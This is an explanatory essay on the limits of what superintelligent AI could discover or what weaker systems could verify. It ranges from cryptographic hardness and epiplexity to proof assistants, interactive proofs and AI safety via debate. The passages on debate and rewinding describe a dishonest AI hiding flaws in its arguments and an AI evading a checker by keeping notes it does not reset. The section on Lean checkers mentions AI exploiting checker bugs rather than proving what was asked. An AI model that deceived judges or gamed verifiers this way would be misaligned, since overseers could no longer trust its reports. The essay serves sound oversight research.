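The theorem implies that if secure private-key encryption or digital signatures are possible, some patterns with short, fast descriptions will stay hidden from every feasible system, including a superintelligence. *The program is still there* (2026) examines a search for programs under two different assumptions. If one-way functions exist, any polynomial-time search must miss some short, fast programs. If P = NP, a search could build the program one bit at a time, checking at each step whether some fast program begins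 with the bits found so far.

The result is narrower than it may seem. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) stresses that the result concerns descriptions under a time limit, not certifying that a string is truly random. It also concerns uniformly random strings, which scientific data do not resemble.

### Concepts that examples do not reveal

The usual goal in science and machine learning is to find a rule that fits examples and predicts new cases, which is more modest than finding the shortest program. Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) that even this can be infeasible when the underlying rule is simple.

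A learner can be compared to an eavesdropper, Eve. Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages to her but keeps secret the information needed to decrypt them. Eve can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, so she has an unlimited supply of examples of the decryption rule, each pairing an encrypted message with its original. The rule is simple in the sense that Alice's computer can apply it quickly. If Eve could learn it from her examples, she could read Alice's mail. So if public-key encryption is secure, some simple rules cannot feasibly be learned from examples.

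Kearns and Valiant then looked for the simplest rules to which the argument applies. They showed that it covers logical formulae, finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) and shallow threshold circuits (a simplified form of neural network). A feasible method that learned any of these classes from examples would break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than chance. This holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, so a cleverer representation does not help.

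If factoring is feasible, these particular proofs no longer show that the learning problems are hard, although they might still be. Kearns and Valiant also give a general version that works with other encryption schemes. Their definition of learning requires a method to succeed for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples, so the theorem is compatible with the success of real neural networks on photographs or text.

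### How much structure a limited observer can extract

Older measures of information poorly describe how the megabyte looks to someone without the seed. Its Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process, is at most 256 bits because only the seed is random. Its Kᵗ is also low. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced epiplexity to measure how much structure an observer with a fixed computing budget can extract from data.

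The definition uses a two-part code. The observer first writes down a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, then encodes the actual data using those probabilities. Data with probability p take log₂(1/p) bits, so good predictions make the second part short. The program must be able to calculate probabilities and generate samples within T steps. P* is the program that meets this limit and gives the smallest combined length for the two parts.

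```
total length                 = |P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))
epiplexity S_T(X)            = |P*|
time-bounded entropy H_T(X)  = average of log₂(1/P*(X))
```

A program that treats a coin as fair needs a million bits to record a million tosses, even if the coin lands heads 90% of the time. A program that uses perhaps 20 bits to store the number 0.9 needs only about 469,000. The structure in the data is therefore about 20 bits, and the other 469,000 are noise that no model can remove.

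Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for a polynomial-time observer. To such an observer, a megabyte of output generated from a 256-bit random seed is about 8 million bits of noise with nothing to learn. An observer with enough compute to try every seed could describe the same megabyte as a short program and the 256 bits of the seed.

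In this precise sense, computation can create information. In the classical theories, no deterministic process can meaningfully increase the information in its input, but under a time limit, the generator turns 256 bits into nearly 8 million. The order of the data also matters. The product of two large primes is easy to predict when it comes after them, but the primes look random when they come after their product. Finzi and colleagues proved that order matters in this way for any one-way function that merely rearranges its inputs.

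These theorems are about noise, and the corresponding results about structure are much weaker. If one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. For 8 million bits, log₂ n is about 23, which is a tiny amount of structure. The proof also does not identify any such data.

Finzi and colleagues also argue that a learner can extract more structure than is contained in the program that generated its data. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer must work backwards from the clues, which takes a skill the novelist never used. They think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer a learner's best model can be than the generating program, but their evidence comes from experiments and they have not proved it.

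### What the trained models learned

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. The simpler estimate adds up how much worse the network predicted each new item during training than the finished network would have. If predictions improve slowly and for a long time, the network is absorbing a lot of structure. A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. It is typically 2 to 10 times slower and gives estimates several times smaller, although the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. Neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and that a network could train on directly (*Compositional Objectives*, 2026). These estimates describe what particular networks learned, and a shorter program may always exist.

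Several of the experiments use cellular automata. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Under rule 30, a single 1 grows like this:

```
0001000
0011100
0110010
1101111
```

Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the networks quickly learned everything there was to learn, and time-bounded entropy and epiplexity both stayed low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training and learned a lot of structure. The programs for the three rules are almost the same length and take the same time to run.

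To test the murder-mystery argument, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row. The networks eventually reached the best possible predictions, but the training they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This fits a strategy of trying every possible value of the hidden cells and discarding those that the visible results contradict, a search the generating program does not perform. A second test used random sequences of eight symbols and showed the networks only part of the table of probabilities behind each sequence. They learned to use the part they could see and to infer the rest from the sequence, and measured epiplexity was highest when they needed both skills.

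In another experiment, networks had to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps, either directly or by working through 16 intermediate stages. With a small compute budget, direct prediction worked better, and these networks learned more structure as the budget grew, probably about the shapes that move across the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and had enough compute to run it. The stronger networks had less to learn than the weaker ones, which used an elaborate theory to make up for limited computing power. People usually imagine the reverse, with a superintelligence seeing deep patterns that humans miss.

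Finzi and colleagues regard this as unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data, though slowly. In their model of language data, epiplexity grows as roughly the 0.19th power of computing power while computing power is scarce. A thousandfold increase then extracts less than four times as much structure, and a millionfold increase about 14 times as much. For a fixed dataset, the amount also levels off. Their formula, with the published values for language, gives a ceiling of about 11 gigabytes for a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 3% of the total information. This ceiling assumes that current training trends continue, and a completely different kind of program could exceed it.

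Measured with networks of up to 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers), web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Chess games had more structure when the final position came before the moves rather than after. Networks trained with the position first, which is the harder order, later solved chess puzzles as well as those trained with the moves first, and were significantly better at judging which side had the advantage.

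Chaotic systems combine noise and structure in the same data. In the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, tiny differences grow until the state becomes unpredictable. A language model that saw only the first ten binary digits of each starting coordinate could not predict the later state, but it still learned the butterfly-shaped region where the states end up and how often they visit each part of it.

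### Laws of nature and phases of matter

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies epiplexity to physics and distinguishes what is present in experimental data from what an observer with limited computing power can extract. Two theorems show how large the difference can be.

*Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* (Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf, 2010) assumes nearly ideal data. The experimenter can prepare a system in any state, let it evolve, measure it in any way and repeat. This gives complete snapshots of how every starting state has changed after a given time. The task is to find an equation of motion that accounts for them.

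Part of the difficulty is easy to picture. If a photograph shows that a wheel has moved by a quarter turn, the wheel may have made a quarter turn, or one and a quarter, or two and a quarter. Each possibility implies a different speed. Thirty wheels with two possibilities each allow about a billion combinations. In mathematical terms, a snapshot E and the equation's matrix L satisfy E = e^L, so L is a logarithm of E, and a matrix can have infinitely many logarithms:

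```
L = L₀ + m₁A₁ + m₂A₂ + ...     (m₁, m₂, ... are whole numbers)
```

Only some choices of the whole numbers give a valid law, which must, for example, never make probabilities negative. Cubitt and colleagues showed how to build snapshots for which a valid law exists exactly when a given logic puzzle has a solution. The puzzle comes from an NP-complete variant of 3-SAT in which exactly one of the three variables in each condition must be true. An efficient method of finding laws would therefore make it possible to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

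The proof covers quantum and classical systems, allows for measurement error and holds for any number of snapshots. Cubitt and colleagues also proved that an efficient method exists if P = NP. Finding the equation that best approximates the data, or testing a proposed equation against the data, is equally intractable in general. They also give an algorithm that always finds the right answer and is practical for systems with few degrees of freedom.

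The second theorem concerns phases of matter, such as solid, liquid and magnetic. Schuster, Kufel and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* that, for some unknown quantum states, the work needed to identify the phase must grow exponentially with the correlation range, the distance over which parts of the system affect each other's measured values. This holds even when the experimenter has many copies of the state and a quantum computer.

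The proof takes a simple example of each phase and scrambles it with a short sequence of local operations, much as a cipher scrambles a message. The sequence is too short to change the phase, but no feasible quantum computation can tell the scrambled state from a random state with the same symmetry. Nobody can therefore feasibly tell apart scrambled states from different phases. The result assumes that a problem called learning with errors is hard for quantum computers. A variant of this problem also underlies a US encryption standard that Zhang describes, so an AI that solved the problem could threaten both the standard and this limit on physics.

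### Why the worst case may not be the usual one

Both physics results are about the worst case, so they are compatible with the fact that people have found many laws of nature and can tell ice from water. Schuster and colleagues point out that familiar phases are easy to recognise. The difficult states in their result require forces that act jointly on many particles, and it is still open whether systems with simpler forces can be equally hard to recognise. Cubitt and colleagues ask whether some general physical principle rules out intractable dynamics.

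Physicists have found laws without ever having to solve the general problem. They look for simple equations, choose experiments that isolate a few causes and accept approximations. Science News' *Computers' inability to find physical laws* (2012) suggests that the explanation for their success might lie in people instead of nature, but a machine can do all of these things too.

Liu and Pass's theorem is about the average case over random strings. Encryption is hard to break because its designers choose the distribution of keys so that almost every case is hard, but nobody designed the data of particle physics or biology to hide their origin. A natural process could still behave like a pseudorandom generator by accident, as rule 30 seems to, but it is hard to see how anyone would recognise one, because a failed search looks the same whether a pattern is hidden or absent.

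If a stronger system found the seed behind some natural data that looks random, everyone else could check it by running the generator. Such a discovery would therefore fit version 2 of the claim, not version 3.

### When hardness assumptions fail

All of these results except the NP-hardness proof depend on cryptographic assumptions. The main evidence for such assumptions is that capable people have tried and failed to break ciphers. In 2026, AI systems began to break ciphers that people had failed to break.

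In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage to find the attack. Ivezic notes that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

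Halving a key's strength in bits reduces the number of steps needed to break it to the square root, so a scheme meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps would withstand only 2⁶⁴. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, breaking it would take about 18 seconds instead of about 11 trillion years.

Anthropic also reported a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Zhang notes that neither result compromised a system in use. Two RSA challenge numbers were factored in September, and at least one of them, RSA-896, was factored with known methods. That is evidence that those methods are becoming easier to run, but not much evidence about whether factoring is fundamentally hard.

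Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December could matter more, because it concerns cryptography that people use. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. In late November, 21 cryptographers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such advances and advise on disclosure.

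HAWK is the most informative of these cases because it shows that two years without an attack can be weak evidence of security. The reviewers' failure to find one was evidence only about the methods they had thought of, and a system that thinks of others can find an attack within days. Many research groups can afford $100,000 of computing, so the experts lacked an idea rather than resources. The same caution applies to any claim that a pattern is beyond lesser systems.

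But a broken scheme does not show that every pattern can be found. The theorems about pseudorandomness require only that a single one-way function exists, and HAWK, RSA and AES are just a few of the candidates. Liu and Pass mention a function, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, that is one-way if any one-way function exists. Even if an AI broke every cipher now in use, it would also have to find a feasible way to invert Levin's function to show that no pattern of this kind can stay hidden.

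## How a weaker system can check what it could not find

Version 3 of the claim requires discoveries that lesser systems cannot check at all, unlike the seed of a pseudorandom megabyte, which anyone who receives it can check. The main theoretical objection to version 3 is that a weak checker can confirm far more than one would expect, including some answers that take more computing to produce than the checker will ever have.

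### Certificates

A certificate is the evidence that makes a "yes" answer in NP easy to check. *MIP*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. A network of 1,000 points has about 10⁴⁷⁷ possible colourings, and finding a valid one is an NP-complete problem. Anyone given a colouring can check it by going through the links once.

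A checking procedure has to be complete and sound. It is complete if every true statement has a certificate that the checker accepts, and sound if no certificate can make the checker accept a false statement. Soundness doesn't depend on who wrote the certificate, so even a superintelligence trying to deceive the checker could not get it to accept a false statement.

"No" answers are harder to check. Nobody knows of a short certificate that a network has no valid three-colouring, and a list of every failed colouring would be far too long to read.

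### Why a small program can vouch for a long proof

A proof is a certificate for a theorem, but mathematicians leave out steps they expect readers to fill in, so checking an ordinary proof takes expertise. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author must spell out every step, and each step must apply a fixed rule. One rule, for example, allows the author to conclude "B" from "A" and "A implies B". Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the steps, only has to confirm that each one fits a rule, so the check doesn't depend on the author's ability or on whether the author is a person or a machine.

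Formal proofs are longer than human ones. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow, 2026) defines the de Bruijn factor as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A reader of Fortnow's blog reported factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, which turned ten pages of argument into the equivalent of 10,000. A computer can still read a proof of that length quickly, and AI can now write the code.

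The kernel itself might contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in the kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving what they had asked for, though Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, and by December there were 36. Breitner also built a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, and mathematicians used it on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

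A checker can verify a proof without knowing what it is about or why it works. A formal proof also does not show that a theorem matters. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Checking by asking questions

In the 1980s computer scientists found that a checker can do more if it may make random choices and question the prover, the system that is trying to convince it. For example, a checker may need to know whether two networks are the same except for how their points are labelled. If they are, the relabelling that matches them is a certificate. If they are different, no short certificate is known, and two networks of only 20 points allow 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings. But a prover can still convince the checker that they are different by answering its randomly chosen questions.

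1. The checker tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two networks.
2. It relabels the points of that network at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two networks the checker started from.
4. If the answer is wrong, the checker rejects the claim. If it is right, they repeat the test with a new toss.

When the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell which one it received. When they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so even an unlimited intelligence can only guess. A cheating prover passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Similarly, somebody with no palate can use a blind tasting to test whether an expert can tell two wines apart.

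### How far a weak checker can reach

Questioning also works for enormous calculations. Suppose a prover claims to have added up a formula over every combination of zeros and ones. With two variables the sum has only four terms:

```
f(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y
f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1) = 0 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 10
```

The checker asks for the sum over y alone, with x left as a variable, and an honest prover answers 4x + 3. Setting x to 0 and then to 1 and adding the results gives 3 + 7 = 10, as it should. The checker next picks a random number for x, say 5, which makes the prover's answer 23. The checker can then compute f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 5 + 18 = 23 itself.

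A prover who claimed the total was 11 would have to give a different line, such as 5x + 3. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost certainly exposes the lie. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker needs only 100 rounds, each fixing one variable, and one evaluation of f at the end. A false total almost always forces the prover to make another false claim in each round, and the checker tests the last claim directly by evaluating f. Replacing "A and B" with A × B and "not A" with 1 − A turns logical questions into sums of this kind.

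Building on this method, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a prover can establish by answering a polynomial-time checker's questions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in any board game with a polynomial limit on the number of moves.

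| Theorem | Who or what supplies the proof | What a polynomial-time checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| PCP theorem | a written proof in a special encoding | any "yes" answer in NP, by reading a few bits |
| IP = PSPACE | one prover | any answer that polynomial memory suffices to find |
| MIP = NEXP | two or more provers who cannot communicate | "yes" answers with exponentially long certificates |
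| MIP* = RE | such provers, sharing quantum entanglement | that a program will eventually stop |

An ordinary proof can fail because of a single wrong step anywhere in it. Under the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a proof can be encoded so that the effects of any error spread across the whole text. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a checker can then learn something about whether the proof is valid by reading just three bits at random positions. If each spot check catches a false proof about half the time, the chance that 20 checks all miss it is about one in a million. The prover has to commit to the text before the checker chooses where to look.

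Separate provers help because neither can adjust its answers to fit the other's, which is also why detectives question suspects in different rooms. In an example from Ji and colleagues, two provers claim that the points of a network can be divided into two groups so that at least 90% of the links run between the groups. The checker picks a random link, sends each prover one of the link's two ends, chosen at random, and asks which group that point is in. The provers must name the same group if they received the same point, and different groups if they received different points. Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time. If no division puts more than 60% of the links between the groups, provers pass at most 90% of the time, whatever they agreed beforehand. By repeating the test enough times, the checker can tell the two cases apart, although it reads only two bits in each round and never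 sees the division.

MIP = NEXP extends this to certificates too long for any checker to read. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so some problems have no short certificates, yet a fast checker can confirm their "yes" answers. Most experts believe PSPACE is also larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Ji and colleagues proved that a checker can verify much more when the provers share entanglement, a quantum link between separated systems, even though it could also help them cheat by coordinating their answers. Two entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time checker that a program will eventually stop, even if it runs longer than any limit that could be calculated in advance. The result covers only programs that stop. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves a counterpart for programs that run forever, using a different mathematical model of entanglement.

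None of the four theorems depends on a hardness assumption, so no AI can undermine them by breaking a cipher. But the checker needs reliable random numbers, and in the last two cases it also needs a guarantee that the provers cannot communicate. The prover may need unlimited computing power, except in the PCP theorem, where a prover who already has an ordinary certificate can feasibly encode it. MIP* = RE also allows the provers unlimited entanglement.

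### Being convinced without learning why

In the test with two networks, the checker already knows which one it chose, so it learns nothing from an honest prover's answers except that the networks differ. Proofs with this property are called zero-knowledge. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists.

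Their method for three-colouring shows how this is possible. The prover has a valid colouring, swaps the three colours around at random and puts the colour of each point in its own locked box. The boxes stand for encryption. The checker picks one link, and the prover opens the boxes at its two ends, which must contain different colours. They then repeat this with a new random swap and new boxes.

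If the network has no valid colouring, at least one link in every round joins two points of the same colour. With 1,000 links, the chance that a cheating prover goes undetected is at most 999/1,000 in one round and less than one in a million over 14,000 rounds. The checker sees only pairs of different colours in random order. It could have written down such pairs itself, so it learns nothing about the colouring.

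Whether a theorem has a Lean proof of at most a million lines is also a question in NP. An AI that had found such a proof of a famous conjecture could therefore convince everyone that the proof exists without revealing a line of it. This check would justify people in believing the theorem, even though they would have no idea why it was true. The example does not show that any proof is beyond human understanding, because the prover withholds the explanation on purpose.

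### Debate between AI systems

Many questions have no formal definition of a right answer, such as whether a contract is fair or a research paper is sound. A checker then has to rely on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a formula. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem become false when a computation may consult a black box such as human judgement. A second prover that competes with the first can make up for this.

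*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. In one example, a debater called Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 169. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above it, so at least one of hers is false. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a false count, and Alice divides it again. After about ten steps, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes about 100 steps.

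If both sides play perfectly, debates of this kind can settle every problem in PSPACE. Whether AI systems trained to debate would behave this way depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues called an empirical question. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

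In theory, the judge needs very little time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation by a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob points to one that is wrong. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to locate that gate and three more to check it.

All of this assumes Bob can find the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debates with people and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a challenge number that primality tests show to be composite, although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least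 one claim is false, but would have to know something about the factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat debate, because a judge could notice how different the two sides' arguments are. They found no such difference in their debaters' arguments about physics questions.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and theorists have since found partial solutions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate in 2023 in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the calculation. However, the debaters must be able to write out a full argument that people could in principle check, which rules out many of the shortcuts that would make a stronger system worth consulting.

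*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, Bob gives each a probability, and Alice then has to choose one and argue that Bob's number is too high or too low. If she does not know where her own argument fails, she cannot reliably find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, so hiding the flaw gains her nothing. Bob needs computing power comparable to hers. However, he can also defeat a correct argument by slightly lowering the probabilities he gives to many of its parts, so Alice can count on winning only with arguments that survive such small changes. The first version of the paper defined that condition wrongly, which left an error in its main theorem. A corrected version appeared in July 2026.

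*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. In its example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is this fragile. Honesty is then each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box.

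Long mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, so debate is least useful for an informal proof with a thousand essential steps. A judge who cannot rely on the debaters to find a flaw may have to examine nearly every step. A computer can check every step of a formal proof with little computation, which avoids the problem.

Other theorists want to avoid assuming that one debater is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single prover for calculations whose result does not change if a small share of the human answers are wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this more efficient by returning the AI to a saved state between questions, so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. In a test, the checker consulted the black box about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times for the full calculation.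 Rewinding needs no cryptography, but it fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the checker does not reset.

It is less clear how well these theorems apply to real arguments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that proofs about debate sometimes have to assume that separate pieces of evidence are independent, which is difficult to establish. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) observes that AI systems often have the same weights and training data, so evidence from them may be especially prone to shared errors.

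### What can still escape a checker

An honest prover with limited power may know that something is true but be unable to prove it. To prove under questioning that the first player can force a win on a huge Go board, the prover would have to know perfect play, and an AI that plays far better than any human still may not know it. Proof is more feasible when the AI got its answer by running a specific program. In some proof systems, including the one Guan and colleagues built, an honest prover does little more work than the original calculation took, and a laptop can then confirm the program's output.

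That may not confirm that the output is true. If a neural network rates a conjecture as almost certainly correct, the laptop can verify that the network gave this rating, but not that the conjecture is true. Barnes and Christiano observe that human experts, too, are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that a layperson could check. The most plausible example of version 3 is a stronger system with excellent mathematical intuition but no proof. People could test its intuition on conjectures that someone later settles, and come to trust its judgement in general, but they could not check its judgement on a particular conjecture that remains unsettled.

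Someone must also confirm that a formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero. An author who forgets this can prove a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much weaker. One reader of Fortnow's blog thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, though another replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might well exploit a bug. The risk of a wrong statement is small for a classic problem, because many people can state the problem and compare it with the code. The risk would be greater if an AI proved theorems about its own concepts, with definitions thousands of pages long. The kernel could still check the proof, but people might not know what the AI had proved.

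Checking claims about nature requires observations as well. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the result is never revealed. A proof can establish that a theory predicts a certain particle mass, but only an experiment can show whether the particle has that mass. People could also test an AI's physical theory without understanding it, by comparing its predictions with their measurements, provided that they could build the instruments and that the predicted events happened soon enough to observe.

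## Whether complete comprehension of mathematics or physics is possible

Two provers who share entanglement can convince a laptop that a program will eventually stop, but no machine can work out for every program whether it will. This is a problem for version 4 of the claim, in which an AI system comprehends mathematics or physics absolutely. "Absolutely" could mean at least four things:

- The system knows every truth in the field.
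- It can decide every question in the field, given enough time.
- It has the best possible explanation of everything in the field.
- It fully understands itself, as part of the world it studies.

A physicist might know the final laws of nature and still be unable to work out much of what follows from them.

### Deciding every question

The busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962, turns the halting problem into a list of numbers. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step it reads one cell. Depending on the symbol there and on which of its n states it is in, it writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and either enters a new state or halts. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros and halts at all. The winner with two states, A and B, has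 four rules:

```
A reads 0: write 1, move right, go to B
A reads 1: write 1, move left,  go to B
B reads 0: write 1, move left,  go to A
B reads 1: write 1, move right, halt
```

Starting in state A, the machine halts on its sixth step and leaves four 1s on the tape, so S(2) = 6. The other known values are S(1) = 1, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870.

An algorithm that could compute S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine ever halts, one would run it for S(n) steps, and if it were still going, it would never stop. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so none computes S. The same limit appears in ordinary algebra. As Zhang explains, any program can be translated into a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can tell for every such equation whether it has a solution.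 A search may find a solution, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. For example, x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has a solution, but the numbers have 17 digits and nobody found them until 2019.

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that even an exotic machine could not escape the limits on what ordinary computers can compute. A quantum computer can simulate any known physical process, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though far more slowly. If so, new physics-based hardware can only make computation faster. This is a well-supported belief about nature rather than a theorem, but if it is true, no machine can decide every question in mathematics.

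The theorem does not establish which values of S are out of reach, and pessimistic predictions have been wrong. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady solved it, and in 1990 predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). An online collaboration, mostly of people without academic posts, proved it in 2024. The proof, described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), sorts 181,385,789 machines into those that halt and those that do not, with the proof assistant Coq checking every case. General methods dealt with all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern.

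For machines with six states, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound for S(6) that is a tower of tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). The height of that tower is itself a tower of tens, whose height is a tower of eight tens. Finding S(6) also requires deciding whether a machine called Antihydra, discovered in 2024, ever halts. In effect it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if, at some point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. That looks extremely unlikely, but a proof that it never happens would have to deal with a problem much like the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture. AI solvers sped up work on the six-state machines in September 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), and by 30 October BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 that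 nobody had decided.

### What the usual axioms leave open

Mathematicians normally work from a short list of axioms about sets called ZF, or ZFC when it includes the axiom of choice. Nearly all known mathematics follows from these axioms. The Gödel-Rosser theorem applies to ZF and to any other consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program can list. For any such set, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

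Gödel's 1931 argument assumed slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 with a sentence R about the list of all possible proofs, arranged by length and then alphabetically. R is a statement about numbers that is true exactly when every proof of R on the list comes after a disproof of R.

1. Suppose the axioms prove R. If they are consistent, no disproof comes earlier on the list, and the axioms suffice to confirm this by going through the finitely many earlier entries. But that amounts to disproving R, so the axioms are inconsistent after all.
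2. Suppose the axioms disprove R. Then no proof of R comes before the disproof, and any proof further down the list has the disproof before it. The axioms suffice to confirm both facts, which amounts to proving R, and again they are inconsistent.

Gödel also showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. The busy beaver game provides a concrete example. A Turing machine with n states, for some n, can search through every proof from ZF and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. If ZF proved the value of S(n), it could also prove that the machine was still running after S(n) steps and would therefore never halt, which would prove ZF's consistency. So ZF cannot settle S(n) for this n or any larger one.

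*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) presented the first explicit machine for which the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle whether it halts. It had 7,910 states. It tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman rather than searching for a contradiction, and it relies on a result of his that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records a 432-state machine in August 2025 and four improvements between 11 and 21 October 2026, three of them made with help from AI models, that reduced the number to 215. The bound is the same with or without the axiom of choice. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine from November 2026, but it searches for a contradiction in a weaker theory, New Foundations, and ZF can prove that it never halts.

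ZF therefore suffices to determine S(5) but first fails somewhere between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson once conjectured that it fails by 20 states. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025), he considered lowering his guess to 7, 8 or 9. If the lower guess is right, there is a machine with at most nine states for which ZF cannot settle whether it halts.

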